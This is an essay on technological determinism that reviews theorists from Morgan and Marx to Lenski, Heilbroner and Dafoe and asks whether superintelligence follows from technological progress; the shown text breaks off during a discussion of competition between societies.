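# Does technological progress drive social evolution, and does superintelligence follow from it?

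## What exactly is being claimed?

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops largely by its own logic and strongly shapes society. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that hand-mills bring feudal lords and steam-mills bring industrial capitalists. Some writers on artificial intelligence go further. They hold that the process that took people from stone tools to steam engines leads naturally, or even unavoidably, to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field that matters.

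A person can hold either claim without the other, but this is hard to see until the terms, especially "technology", are defined.

### Technology, narrow and broad

In the narrow sense, technology means artefacts such as ploughs, looms, reactors and chips. In the broad sense, it also includes techniques, such as crop rotation or long division, and ways of organising people, such as the assembly line or the tax office. *Relations That Constitute Technology and Media That Make a Difference* (Rammert, 1999) widens the usual definition of technology, as tools or material artefacts, to include the practices of making and using machines and techniques that have no material form. The wider definition has some merit, because a loom produces no cloth in a village where nobody can weave.

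The broad sense of "technology", though, is a problem for the claim that technology drives society. Suppose a kingdom sets up a salaried bureaucracy to collect its taxes. If a bureaucracy counts as a technology, the same event changes both the kingdom's technology and its organisation. No society could then change its organisation without also changing its technology, so the claim would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about the effects of ploughs or looms.

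The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in the 1990s that if the definition of technology includes social factors, then those factors partly explain social change, and the explanation is no longer a technological one. He therefore restricted the term "technology" to physical artefacts and machines, plus the material elements that go into producing them. MacIntyre (2015) takes up his argument in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*.

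*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares the Aztecs with the Spaniards of 1519, whose civilisations had developed apart for over 10,000 years. (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.) Both peoples had irrigation, terracing, currency and the concept of zero. The same list includes monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. The list may be adequate evidence that societies with similar problems end up alike, but its second half can't help show that technology made them alike, because institutions such as monarchies and bureaucracies are what needs explaining.

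The narrow sense also has awkward cases. Writing is a technique that needs an artefact to write on, and a trained AI model is a file of numbers that does nothing without a machine to run it. A workable rule is to count a technique as technology if whoever makes the claim can describe it without mentioning the social arrangement it is meant to explain.

### Social evolution, drivers and determinism

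Social evolution means long-run change in the scale and organisation of human societies, including the breakup of a state into villages. The term no longer implies improvement, though many nineteenth-century theorists ranked societies from savage to civilised and considered each stage better than the last.

To call technology the driver of social evolution is to say that if technology had developed differently, societies would have developed very differently, while comparable differences in religion or law would have mattered less. A driver need not be the only cause, but it must be more than a necessary condition. Cities need oxygen, but nobody thinks oxygen drives urbanisation. The claim can still be true if society also influences technology, as long as technology influences society much more. Smith asks to what extent, and by what means, technology determines social forms, and anyone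 who calls technology the driver needs to answer both questions.

MacIntyre gives an example of how hard this can be to judge. People crossing a field wear a footpath. The path is convenient, so more people use it, and they keep it open without intending to. He thinks many modern technologies, such as smartphones, work like this, because each person who adopts one gives others a reason to do the same. But the walkers had somewhere to go before there was a path. Feedback of this kind shows that artefacts shape conduct, but not whether they shape it more than conduct shapes them.

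Determinism is a stronger claim than that technology drives social change. In the only version Bimber regards as genuine, the present state of technology and the laws of nature leave society just one possible future. Once a country adopts the railway, for example, it needs telegraphs and steel plants, then a pool of labour, capital, banks and insurers. Bimber rejects two looser versions. One attributes social change to a society's devotion to efficiency, but he replies that people could abandon that norm if they all agreed to. The other rests on the unforeseen side effects of inventions, but all human action has such effects, not just invention.

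MacIntyre finds Bimber's surviving version implausibly strong and doubts that anyone has held it in a pure form. He proposes replacing "inevitable" with "inexorable". He thinks technology changes through variation and selective retention, an evolutionary process that nobody steers and that can take different courses in different societies. The philosopher Tim Lewens objects that artefacts do not reproduce: people make each one on purpose, so there is no blind copying for selection to work on. MacIntyre answers that cultures retain and pass on useful designs, and that this is enough copying for selection to work. Whoever is right about copying, the distinction between "inevitable" and "inexorable" is useful, because a process that nobody can stop may still have no fixed outcome.

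### Superintelligence

The definition of superintelligence used here comes from Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). It is an intellect that far surpasses the best human brains at nearly everything, from creative work in science to general wisdom and dealing with other people. Bostrom left open what it runs on (a computer, a network, cultured brain tissue) and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than a single person at many tasks. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

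Like the narrow definition of technology, that exclusion keeps a claim from being true by definition. If a large firm counted as a superintelligence, social evolution would have produced one centuries ago, and the forecast would be trivial.

Superintelligence also differs from the full automation that Barnett and colleagues predict. Machines with roughly human ability could take over every job if they were cheap and numerous enough, even if none of them were superintelligent. Conversely, a superintelligence could exist in one laboratory while most people went on working.

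### Four premises

The argument that runs all the way from stone tools to superintelligence needs four premises.

1. *Accumulation*: technology builds up over time in a direction, with later inventions resting on earlier ones.
2. *Response*: societies change mainly in response to changes in their technology.
3. *Destination*: the direction leads to machines that exceed human intelligence.
4. *Continuation*: nothing stops the process before it gets there.

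Accumulation, Destination and Continuation are enough, without Response, to conclude that the machines will be built. Response links that conclusion to social evolution. Without it, superintelligence would be a product of engineering and commerce, and there would be no reason to describe it as the place where societies had been heading. Response may also support the conclusion indirectly. If societies mostly adjust to their technology, then laws and protest movements can do little to slow its development, which makes Continuation easier to believe.

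So a historian could accept Accumulation and Response and still expect stagnation, because she thinks that useful ideas get harder to find or that energy will run short. She would then be denying Continuation. Or she could deny Destination, because she thinks that engines and materials have improved for centuries without any tendency towards minds.

Conversely, an economist might reject Response and still expect superintelligence. He believes that law, kinship and religion made societies what they are. But he also sees firms paying for cheaper thinking, expects them to keep paying, and knows of no physical law that rules out superintelligence. He bases his prediction on the market and doesn't need a theory of history to make it.

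Barnett and colleagues are closer to this economist's view than their tone suggests. They write that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the future course of civilisation "to a first approximation". Incentives are facts about societies, so by Bimber's standard this view would not be technological determinism, or would be so at most in part.

The premises are not wholly separate. Destination involves a direction, so it presupposes some accumulation, but only in computing and the fields that contribute to it. The forecast would be the same even if pottery had not improved since Roman times. The prediction about AI does not require accumulation across all of technology, which is a much bigger claim.

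### Possible, likely, default, unavoidable

People who agree on the premises may still draw stronger or weaker conclusions about superintelligence. It is *possible* if no law of nature rules it out, and *likely* if it has a better than even chance of arriving by a stated date. It is the *default* if it will arrive unless people act to prevent it, and *unavoidable* if it will arrive whatever they do.

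These claims can't simply be ranked from weakest to strongest, because an outcome can be the default without being likely. When the owners of a house go away in a freezing winter, burst pipes are the default, but they are unlikely because the owners know this and leave the heating on. An estimate of what is likely includes a guess about how people will behave, which a claim about the default leaves out. Someone confident enough that governments would prevent superintelligence could consistently think that it is the default and that it is unlikely.

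Writers often slide between stronger and weaker versions of the claim, and Barnett and colleagues do it within a sentence. They write that machines that fully replace human labour "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable", which infers a certainty from a likelihood. Their essay also claims, more carefully, that where a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, efforts to prevent it will fail, though delay and regulation may be possible. This conditional claim could well be true, but to conclude from it that full automation is inevitable, one would have to be sure that full automation offers such advantages.

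The thesis should also include a deadline. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to produce benefits and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. That is a reasonable reply about cloning, but it means that without a deadline, no amount of successful restraint could count against the general thesis.

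Bostrom's paper, by contrast, states its conditions explicitly. He expected superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. One of his estimates put the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹², and if speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would match the brain between 2004 and 2008. With a higher estimate of 10¹⁷ operations, they would match it between about 2015 and 2024. He did not trust the doubling trend for more than about fifteen years. Beyond that, he wrote, one can only study what is physically feasible, and such studies show at best what will happen if people want it, not when. His later "technological completion conjecture" is also conditional. It holds that humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities that technology could provide if development efforts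 do not effectively cease.

To justify the word "unavoidable", Accumulation, Destination and Continuation must each be very probable. If each had a probability of 0.8 and they were independent, all three would hold with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is barely "likely". These numbers are invented, and the premises are not independent, but the conjunction can never be more probable than the least probable premise.

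### Natural and good

A "natural outcome" is one that follows from the ordinary working of a process, as famine follows from a failed harvest. Superintelligence could be natural in this sense whether it would be good or terrible, so how likely it is and how good it would be are separate questions.

Barnett and colleagues do keep these questions apart. They argue first that full automation is inevitable, and then that it is desirable because it would bring material abundance and medical cures. Their case for hurrying depends on the second argument. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts the inevitability but not the desirability. It argues that if governments stopped depending on their citizens for valuable labour, those citizens would not necessarily live well. They would have to rely on the kindness of rulers, or on whatever power remains to people whose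 work nobody needs. Likewise, *human agency at stake* takes automation to be inevitable, but it denies that this inevitability is what curtails human agency.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies come sooner and which later. This requires him to give up little of the four premises, since a process could have a fixed end point even if the order of the steps varies. That order may determine whether the end point is good, for instance if defences against a dangerous machine arrive before the machine does.

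### What evidence would bear on each premise

Accumulation can be tested against the record of invention. If inventors who knew nothing of each other repeatedly invented the same devices in much the same order, then something besides individual choice sets the direction of invention. Techniques that societies lost, or needs that different societies met in quite different ways, would be evidence against Accumulation.

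Testing Response requires data on many societies over thousands of years, with technology and organisation scored separately and dated well enough to show which changed first. Rival causes such as warfare and religion must be scored too. Finding iron tools and large states in the same places would not be enough, since the states may have paid for the smelting.

The evidence for or against Destination comes from physics and neuroscience, which constrain what a machine could be, and from the performance of actual AI systems, not from the history of the plough. The relevant questions about performance are how many fields these systems have mastered and whether each generation speeds up work on the next, the feedback loop that people call an intelligence explosion.

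The claim that technological progress will continue assumes that nothing will stop it, so the relevant evidence is whatever has stopped technologies before or might do so again. That includes slowing growth, shortages of energy or money, catastrophe, and deliberate refusal. Barnett and colleagues point out that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants did the same job for nearly the same price. Those restrictions are therefore weak evidence about whether countries would keep a ban that meant giving up much more.

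## Which theorists made technology the main driver of social change?

The premise that societies change mainly in response to their technology has a long history in anthropology and sociology. Five theorists, writing between the 1840s and 2005, each proposed a chain of causes that starts with tools or techniques and ends with governments, classes and beliefs. They disagree about which aspect of technology has these effects, with candidates including food, productive power, energy and information. The choice largely determines which objections a theory must answer.

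### Inventions and the food supply

In *Ancient Society* (1877), the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan divided the human past into seven periods. Each period after the first begins with an invention or a new kind of food.

| Period | What opens it | Peoples placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Lower savagery | The beginning of the human race | None that survived |
| Middle savagery | Fish as food, and fire | Australians, most Polynesians |
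| Upper savagery | Bow and arrow | Peoples of the Columbia valley |
| Lower barbarism | Pottery | Iroquois, Cherokees |
| Middle barbarism | Domestic animals (Old World); irrigated maize, adobe and stone building (New World) | Aztecs, Peruvians, ancient Britons |
| Upper barbarism | Iron smelting | Greeks of Homer's age, Germans of Caesar's time |
| Civilisation | Phonetic alphabet and written literature | Greeks after Homer |

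Morgan called these inventions "tests of progress" and offered them provisionally, until someone knew enough about the history of food to use that instead. An invention can mark progress without causing it. Morgan himself noted, for example, that pottery presupposes village life, so the village came first. The tests can also give odd results. Most Polynesians lacked pottery and, he believed, the bow, so he put them with the Australians near the bottom. Yet when Europeans arrived, Hawaii had ruling chiefs, tribute and large irrigated fields.

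Morgan's causal argument is about food. Once people could cook fish, they could find food on every coast and river, so they no longer depended on the climate of their first home and could spread over most of the earth. Gardening tied them to villages. Iron gave them a better plough, animals pulled it across whole fields, and for the first time there was enough food for dense populations. Morgan thought it unlikely that any government had held together half a million people before field agriculture, except perhaps among herders on the plains or where people irrigated their gardens.

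Morgan wrote that the kinds of things people could own multiplied along with their ways of getting food. Herds and cleared fields were worth inheriting, and the children who had worked on them seemed to have a better claim than distant kin, so inheritance passed from the clan to the children. Wealth, slavery and public office then set some families above the rest, and eventually a state based on territory and property replaced a society based on kinship.

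But Morgan was only partly a technological determinist. He traced government and the family back to "a few primary germs of thought" that developed over time, and he treated their history as a separate line of evidence from the history of inventions. In his account, technology explains the size and wealth of societies much better than it explains their customs.

Morgan also ranked peoples. He called the Aryan family, roughly the speakers of Indo-European languages, the highest type of mankind, and he thought American Indians had inferior mental endowments. He suggested that a diet of meat and milk had given Aryans and Semites their supposed superiority. The argument linking food to population and population to government doesn't depend on this ranking, because a plough feeds as many people whoever uses it. Fernlund (2020), in *The Great Battle of the Books*, calls the idea that societies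 can evolve, and can therefore be compared and graded, central to modern history. But one can compare societies by size or by layers of government without grading the people in them.

Morgan's assumption that living peoples show how earlier societies lived is harder to remove from his scheme. He supposed, for example, that the ancestors of the Greeks had once lived much as the Iroquois did. He had few dated excavations, so such comparisons were his main evidence for the order of his periods.

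The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked the comparison in 1896, in *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology*. The comparison works only if the same custom always has the same cause, and Boas argued that it doesn't. Some tribes have clans because a large group split up, and others because small groups joined together. Two tribes with clans may therefore have had opposite histories, and neither shows us an earlier stage of the other. Boas wanted anthropologists to reconstruct what had happened to each people, including what it had borrowed from its neighbours, before they looked for general laws. This approach became known as historical particularism.

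The peoples of the Pacific Northwest, among whom Boas did much of his fieldwork, are a more direct problem for the chain. They lived by fishing, hunting and gathering, grew almost no food and made no pottery, but they had hereditary nobles and slaves. Morgan thought the contrasts of condition that slavery brings were unknown before upper barbarism. A defender can reply that salmon runs gave these peoples a surplus they could dry and store, which still explains their hierarchy by food. That seems right, but it means that much of what Morgan's scheme attributes to inventions was due to the river.

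### Productive forces and the relations of production

Karl Marx copied excerpts from Morgan into notebooks between 1880 and 1882. His collaborator Friedrich Engels used them for *The Origin of the Family, Private Property and the State* (1884), in which he adopted Morgan's periods and called the bow, the iron sword and the firearm the decisive weapons of their ages. Marx had already held his own theory for more than thirty years when he took these notes. His best-known summary of it is the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*.

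The chain begins with the productive forces, which are tools, raw materials and workers' strength and skill. Each level of their development goes with certain relations of production, meaning who owns the mill and who has to work for whom. These relations make up the economic structure of society, and law, politics and ways of thinking rest on it. The productive forces keep growing until the existing relations hold them back, and then a period of social revolution begins. Suppose guild rules allow a master to hire only two journeymen. That does little harm while everyone works by hand, but a powered mill needs a hundred workers, so anyone who wants to build one has a reason to abolish the guild.

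Relations of production also affect the productive forces, as Marx insisted when he described how competition compels capitalists to keep buying better machines. If the influence runs both ways, calling the forces primary needs further justification.

G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher, gave the best answer so far in *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* (1978). He read Marx as offering functional explanations, in which a thing exists because of what it does. For example, birds have hollow bones because these help them fly. Likewise, according to Cohen, a society has its particular relations of production because they suit the further growth of its productive forces. Capitalism's effect on machinery is therefore consistent with the theory, since in Cohen's account capitalism exists because of that effect. Cohen counts knowledge of how to organise work as a productive force, but not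 the organisation itself, so his version is not true by definition.

He also claimed that productive forces tend to grow throughout history, because people live in scarcity, are clever enough to find improvements, and are rational enough to adopt them. This is an argument for Accumulation as well as Response, and it starts from human nature rather than the logic of machines.

Jon Elster objected that natural selection explains why useful traits spread in biology, but Cohen had no comparable mechanism for useful relations of production. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism, just as naturalists could see that organs suited their uses before Darwin explained why. He also suggested a mechanism, in which a class able to develop production attracts allies and so tends to win.

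Robert Brenner, however, argued in the 1970s that changes in the relations of production came before improvements in English farming. In his account, the great population losses of the fourteenth century had different results in different parts of Europe. Lords in the east tightened serfdom, French peasants kept much of the land, and English landlords leased large farms to tenants who had to compete for them. Farming methods had not differed enough beforehand to explain this, so Brenner attributed it to the relative strength of lords and peasants in each region. Competition between tenants then improved English farming.

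Scholars still dispute whether Marx was a technological determinist. William Shaw, in a 1979 article, said that he was, and the sentence about hand-mills and steam-mills supports this reading. But *Capital* describes capitalists who first gathered craftsmen under one roof with their old tools, then divided up the work, and only later brought in machines. In that account, a change in who worked for whom preceded the new technology. Bimber, using his strict definition, concluded that Marx was not a determinist. Marx as Cohen interprets him isn't a determinist by that definition either, although he does make technology the driver of social change.

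The German sociologist Max Weber offered a rival explanation in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). Calvinists and similar Protestants regarded steady work as a calling and disapproved of spending the proceeds, and Weber thought this outlook had helped to create modern capitalism. In one of his examples, cloth merchants buy from peasant weavers at an easy pace until a young man from a merchant family goes out to the villages, picks his weavers carefully, supervises them closely, cuts prices and reinvests his profits. His competitors must do the same or go out of business. Weber wrote that this often happened without any factory or power loom. In a debate in 1910 he also rejected Marx's hand-mill sentence, because hand-mills had been used under every kind of economic order.

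Weber denied that he meant to replace a one-sided materialism with an equally one-sided account based on ideas. His claim still challenges Response, since a driver has to matter more than comparable differences in religion or law. Later evidence complicates his account. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found in 2009 that Protestants' higher literacy could account for their economic advantage in nineteenth-century Prussia. Religion still played a part, because Protestants could read as a result of Luther's wanting them to read the Bible.

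### Slow laws and fast machines

In *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn focused more on the timing of social change than on its stages. He divided culture into a material part, such as houses, factories and machines, and a non-material part that includes customs, laws and beliefs. Within non-material culture, he called the rules for managing material conditions *adaptive culture*. When machines change, these rules have to change too, but they do so later, and the delay is called a *cultural lag*.

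Ogburn explained the process by invention, accumulation, diffusion and adjustment. Most inventions combine existing things, so the more things exist, the more inventions are possible. Ten elements can form 45 different pairs, while twenty can form 190. Ogburn also collected cases of several people independently making the same invention. Inventions then spread from one society to another, and institutions adjust. He thought laws accumulate less readily than tools because a new law usually replaces an old one and its advantages are harder to demonstrate.

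Industrial accidents were one of his examples. Under the common law, an injured American worker usually had to prove that his employer was at fault, and he could lose the case if a fellow worker had caused the accident. These rules were tolerable in small workshops with hand tools. After the Civil War, powered machinery made serious injuries common, but the first lasting state laws that compensated workers regardless of fault came only in 1911, some forty years later.

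But the forty years may reflect a political fight as easily as slow adjustment, because employers gained from the old rules and had reason to defend them. John Mueller complained in 1938 that Ogburn's followers compared things that have no common measure, since nobody can say how far a law is behind a machine. C. Wright Mills added in 1959 that people who speak of lag present a judgement about which changes ought to have happened as if it were a fact about their order. The theory is also difficult to refute, because an institution that changes after a machine does counts as having adjusted, and one that stays the same counts as lagging. A test would require saying in advance which institution will change, in what direction and by when.

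Ogburn later conceded that ideology or politics, and not only technology, could be the part of a culture that changes first, though he thought technology had usually done so in the modern West. His view is reasonable as a claim about two centuries of history, but it doesn't establish a law of social evolution.

### Energy

By the 1930s, Boas and his students had made grand theories of social evolution unfashionable in American anthropology. Leslie White, who taught at the University of Michigan, revived them. The encyclopedia article *Leslie A. White* quotes a 1973 judgment that for years he "stood alone" in believing that Morgan and other nineteenth-century evolutionists were on the right track.

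White began from physics. In *The Evolution of Culture* (1959), White proposed that one can describe a society of ants, apes or men, like a galaxy or an atom, in terms of energy and its transformations. He had published his law of cultural evolution in 1943, and a later version of it reads:

E × T → C

*E* is the energy a society harnesses per person per year, *T* is the efficiency of the tools that use it, and *C* is the degree of cultural development. The arrow means "leads to" rather than "equals" because White had no unit for *C*. In another version, he replaced *C* with *P* (product), the goods and services the energy yields, which are measurable at least in principle.

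Suppose a farming society harnesses 10 gigajoules per head each year from crops, firewood and oxen, and its tools turn a tenth of this into useful work, or 10 × 0.1 = 1 gigajoule per head. Better ploughs and harnesses double the efficiency to 0.2 and the useful work to 2 gigajoules. Coal then raises the energy harnessed to 50 gigajoules, which at the same efficiency yields 50 × 0.2 = 10 gigajoules of useful work. This shows why White considered energy primary and tools secondary. Efficiency can't exceed 1, so without coal, even perfect tools would have given this society only 10 gigajoules of useful work per head, the same amount it gets with coal and tools that waste four-fifths of the energy.

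He pictured culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle, and ideology, including philosophy and religion, on top. The layers influence one another, but the main influence runs upwards. For example, plough farming produces more grain than the farmers eat, the surplus supports a king and his officials, and priests teach that the gods appointed the king.

White treated domestic animals and cultivated plants as parts of a single Agricultural Revolution, because both gave people control over solar energy stored in living things. Short summaries of his work often separate the two, listing five stages with draught animals before crops. After the Agricultural Revolution came a Fuel Revolution of coal, oil and gas, and then atomic energy. White's 1959 book ends with the fall of Rome, so it gives a full history only up to the agricultural empires.

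Because White's formula uses energy per person, it puts a band of 100 people and a kingdom of a million at the same level of culture if both harness 10 gigajoules per head with equally efficient tools, even though they differ in nearly everything we would call social evolution. Marshall Sahlins, who had studied under White, doubted that early farmers captured more energy per head than foragers did, and he preferred to look at a society's total energy. But total energy rises with population, whatever makes the population grow, so it is weaker evidence that technology was the cause.

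It is also unclear whether energy comes first. *Culture and Energy Usage*, an encyclopedia article that calls White the first social scientist to develop a full energy theory of culture, notes that proponents of such theories emphasise the problem of causality, asking whether a society can alter how much energy it uses, and if so, by what means and to what effect. When a king drafts peasants to dig canals, his order increases the harvest. White would reply that an earlier surplus had made the king possible, but he could give the same kind of reply in any case.

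Julian Steward objected in *Theory of Culture Change* (1955) that a law about culture in general can't explain why particular societies differ. Hunters with the same bows, spears and traps may live in large groups if they hunt herds of caribou or bison, which take many people to drive, and in small bands if their game is scattered. Steward therefore expected social evolution to follow several paths, with similar results only where both technology and environment were similar. He called this *multilinear evolution*.

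White replied that he was writing about the culture of mankind as a whole and did not claim to explain the Shoshone or the Hopi. He was entitled to limit his claim, but the limited claim gives Response much less support, because a rise in humanity's energy use is compatible with almost any arrangement of its societies.

### Information and selection

Gerhard Lenski, an American sociologist, tried to keep White's long view of social evolution while allowing for the variety among societies that Steward emphasized. He developed his ecological-evolutionary theory in books from *Power and Privilege* (1966) to *Ecological-Evolutionary Theory* (2005). He defined technology as information about how to use the resources of the environment to satisfy human needs and desires.

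There are good reasons to measure technology by information rather than energy. The energy a society captures depends partly on what its people know. Two villages with the same soil and rainfall will get different harvests if only one knows how to plough. Some techniques, such as vaccination, change a society without capturing much energy. Most importantly, people can pass information on, whereas a harvest is gone once it is eaten. Villagers can teach their children to plough, and their neighbours can learn by watching. Information can therefore play the part in Lenski's theory that genes play in biology, though it spreads faster because it can pass between living people and not only from parents to offspring.

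Lenski classified societies by how they get their food. The main sequence runs from hunting and gathering, through simple horticulture with digging sticks and advanced horticulture with metal hoes, to simple agrarian societies with the plough, advanced agrarian ones with iron tools, and industrial societies. He placed fishing, herding and maritime societies, which brief accounts often leave out, to the side of this sequence because they depend on particular environments. These societies are his answer to Steward, since a people on the dry steppe can't simply adopt the plough.

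Lenski observed that most societies resist change, and that most of those that ever existed changed little before they disappeared. He explained the enormous change in the world as a whole by selection among societies. For example, a hundred valleys might each have their own band of foragers. In four of them people take up farming, their numbers grow, and every century each farming valley settles or absorbs one other valley. The farmers hold 8 valleys after one century, 64 after four and all hundred after five. This can happen with hardly anyone changing their mind, because some foragers move away and some die. Others copy the farmers, and Lenski considered such copying much more common than independent invention.

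So Response can be true of the world as a whole without being true of every society in it. A conservative society may refuse the plough for a thousand years, until neighbours who use it take over. This is variation and selective retention, as in MacIntyre's account, except that the variants are whole societies. Lenski added that societies survive this selection because they are better at growing and fighting, not because they are happier or more just. He kept the causal claim but dropped the moral ranking that came with it in the nineteenth century.

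Some data support the theory. In 1984 Lenski and Patrick Nolan compared developing countries and found that those with a history of plough farming were ahead of those with a history of hoe farming on several measures of development. One would expect this if plough farming left behind larger towns, more crafts and more experienced governments. But most of the hoe-farming countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, so it is difficult to separate the effects of hoe farming from those of colonial rule, disease and everything else those countries have in common.

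Weber's point about ideas and institutions also applies to inequality. Lenski expected inequality to grow with the surplus that a technology produces, and it broadly did from foragers to agrarian empires. Industrial societies have the largest surplus, yet in 1966 they were less unequal than agrarian ones, which Lenski put down partly to democratic ideology. Income inequality in the United States has risen since about 1980, although the country's type of subsistence hasn't changed. If ideas and politics can change inequality this much within one type of subsistence, much of it is not determined by technology.

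It is also unclear whether selection among societies favours technology. In the thirteenth century the Mongols, who were herders, conquered Song China, which was probably the most technically advanced society in the world. They relied on discipline, horsemanship and siege engineers from the peoples they had already beaten. Lenski could correctly answer that Chinese farming outlasted Mongol rule. But a society that defeats another does so with its tools, organisation and beliefs together, so we can't tell from the victory alone which of them was responsible. Robert Carneiro, for instance, argued that warfare itself caused states to grow.

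### Did any of them expect minds greater than human?

None of the five theories includes a reason to expect them, though some come closer than others.

Morgan argued that progress accelerates roughly geometrically, because every piece of knowledge helps people acquire more. He assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was 100,000 years old, and gave 60,000 of those years to savagery, 35,000 to barbarism and only 5,000 to civilisation. He thought that the brain had grown as inventions multiplied, but he did not predict that greater minds would follow. He wrote that the powers of human intelligence vary only within narrow limits, and he foresaw a "next higher plane of society" with democracy, equal rights and universal education.

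Morgan was also less sure about when civilisation would arise than his periods suggest. He held that it was certain to come at some time, but that its date was an accident and could easily have been several thousand years later. He also guessed that the idea of smelting iron had come to mankind only once, and that without iron everyone would still be a barbarian. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if a whole period of history depended on an idea that occurred to one group of people, we can infer almost nothing about when civilisation would come from the claim that it was certain to come eventually.

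Marx predicted the end of capitalism and came near to predicting full automation. In notebooks of 1857–58, he imagined an automatic system of machinery in which the worker steps aside to watch and regulate it. The machines would embody what he called the "general intellect", society's accumulated human knowledge, but he did not suggest that they would add to it by themselves. Cohen's version of Marx's theory even gives some reason to expect a slowdown, because productive forces grow when people want to escape scarcity, and that motive should weaken as they become rich.

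Ogburn was a professional forecaster as well as a theorist. In 1937 he directed a report for the United States government, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which singled out television, plastics, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker as inventions likely to have large effects. It did not predict the electronic computer, which arrived within a decade. A theorist can be right that inventions accumulate at an increasing rate without being able to predict which ones will come next.

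White expected political units to keep growing until one organisation covered the whole planet, unless atomic war came first. *Xenology*, a study of extraterrestrial civilisations, adopts his view that sources of energy determine every civilisation, perhaps partly because his law does not involve brains. But a law of energy is a poor guide to intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 0.6 gigajoules a year, whether it is proving theorems or watching television. A society could therefore use a hundred times as much energy as before without producing any idea that was beyond its ancestors.

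Lenski's theory is the easiest to extend to superintelligence. If technology is information, a machine that found useful information faster than people could would be a very large advantage, and selection would favour the societies that used it, whether or not their members were better off. This would explain why such machines spread once they existed. But neither the theory nor Lenski's evidence about hoes and ploughs gives us reason to think that anyone can build them, which is the premise called Destination.

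## Why would technology shape society more than society shapes technology?

Most of the older theories describe what a plough or a steam engine does to a society that uses it, but they don't explain why a society that dislikes the effects can't go without the machine. Lenski's answer was that neighbours who use the machine will outgrow a society that doesn't. Later determinists have developed that answer, while many of their critics have asked who decides what the machine will be.

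### What a factory requires

The American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked in *Do Machines Make History?* whether technology develops in a fixed sequence, and how a given technology imposes a social order on the people who use it. He drew both questions from Marx's sentence about hand-mills and steam-mills.

Heilbroner argued that technology develops in a fixed order, at least for the technology of production in societies that want to develop it. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that scientists can forecast in general terms what technology will be able to do in twenty-five years. Most advances are also small steps from what is already known, and nobody was trying to get power from the atom in 1700. He thought the order came from limits on knowledge and skill. Hero of Alexandria described a steam device in antiquity, but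 a useful engine needs large iron cylinders with closely fitting pistons, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great difficulty making. Many industries must also change together, which takes capital that a society accumulates slowly.

He claimed only that the idea was plausible enough to investigate. Some of his steps look too strict. For example, he thought people had to master the steam-mill before they could build hydroelectric plants, although the water turbine developed from the waterwheel. A defender could reply that only a steam-age industry could have built the generators.

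Heilbroner looked to the organisation of work for evidence that inventions shape society, since even a fixed sequence of inventions wouldn't show that. Late medieval craftsmen could work at home and at varying hours. A steam-powered factory needs its workers in one building while the engine is running, and it needs managers to coordinate them. These requirements apply to any factory owner, whatever the owner believes about how people should live.

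The requirements don't determine who the owner is. The Soviet Union ran factories much like those of the capitalist countries, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. Russia's experience in the 1990s supports him, because the country transferred most of its factories to private owners while the machines inside hardly changed.

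Heilbroner also warned against giving machines credit for changes that would have happened without them. Engineers used to say that the typewriter brought women into offices, but women also worked in offices in Japan, where typewriters gave them almost no help. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

He then raised three objections to his own argument. Some societies pursue invention and others don't. Rewards also influence which inventions succeed, so that interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England but succeeded in America, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions. And a labour-saving machine has few buyers where labour is cheap. He concluded that technology is clearly a major historical force only in Western society since about 1700, when markets began to spread inventions automatically and governments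 had little control over them. But if technology shapes history only where markets spread it, then markets must account for much of its effect.

### Competition between societies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe put competition at the centre of his theory in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He observes that the term "technological determinism" is used mostly by critics, to dismiss a claim. He would rather use it for claims that emphasise how technology tends to develop autonomously and to shape society.

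Either tendency can occur without the other. Someone might think that politics explains why governments built nuclear weapons and that the weapons then changed how states deal with one another. Conversely, number theory developed largely by its own logic for centuries and had almost no effect on society until people used it for encryption.

Dafoe calls his mechanism *military-economic adaptationism*. It has three steps:

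1. *Variation*: societies differ in their technologies and in the institutions that go with them.
2. *Competition*: some combinations bring more wealth or military power, and societies that have them gain at the expense of those that don't.
3. *Imitation or elimination*: the losers copy the winners, or they lose territory, people and eventually their independence.

Nineteenth-century Japan is a good illustration. In the 1850s, some of its domains adopted Western ships and guns more eagerly than others. Foreign fleets bombarded Satsuma in 1863 and Chōshū in 1864, and both domains then bought modern weapons and used them to overthrow the shogun in 1868. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and ended the samurai's stipends in 1876. Many of the men who made these changes were samurai with little reason to want their class to disappear, but they thought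 Japan would otherwise fall under foreign control.

This explains why a society can't always go without a machine it dislikes. A ruler who values the old ways may have to give up some of them to keep the rest. It also offers a counterpart to natural selection, which Elster said Cohen lacked. Relations of production that make good use of machines could spread because the societies that have them outsell or defeat the others.

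But the mechanism doesn't determine how each society responds. China faced the same navies, lost wars to them in 1842 and 1860, and changed its institutions much more slowly than Japan did.

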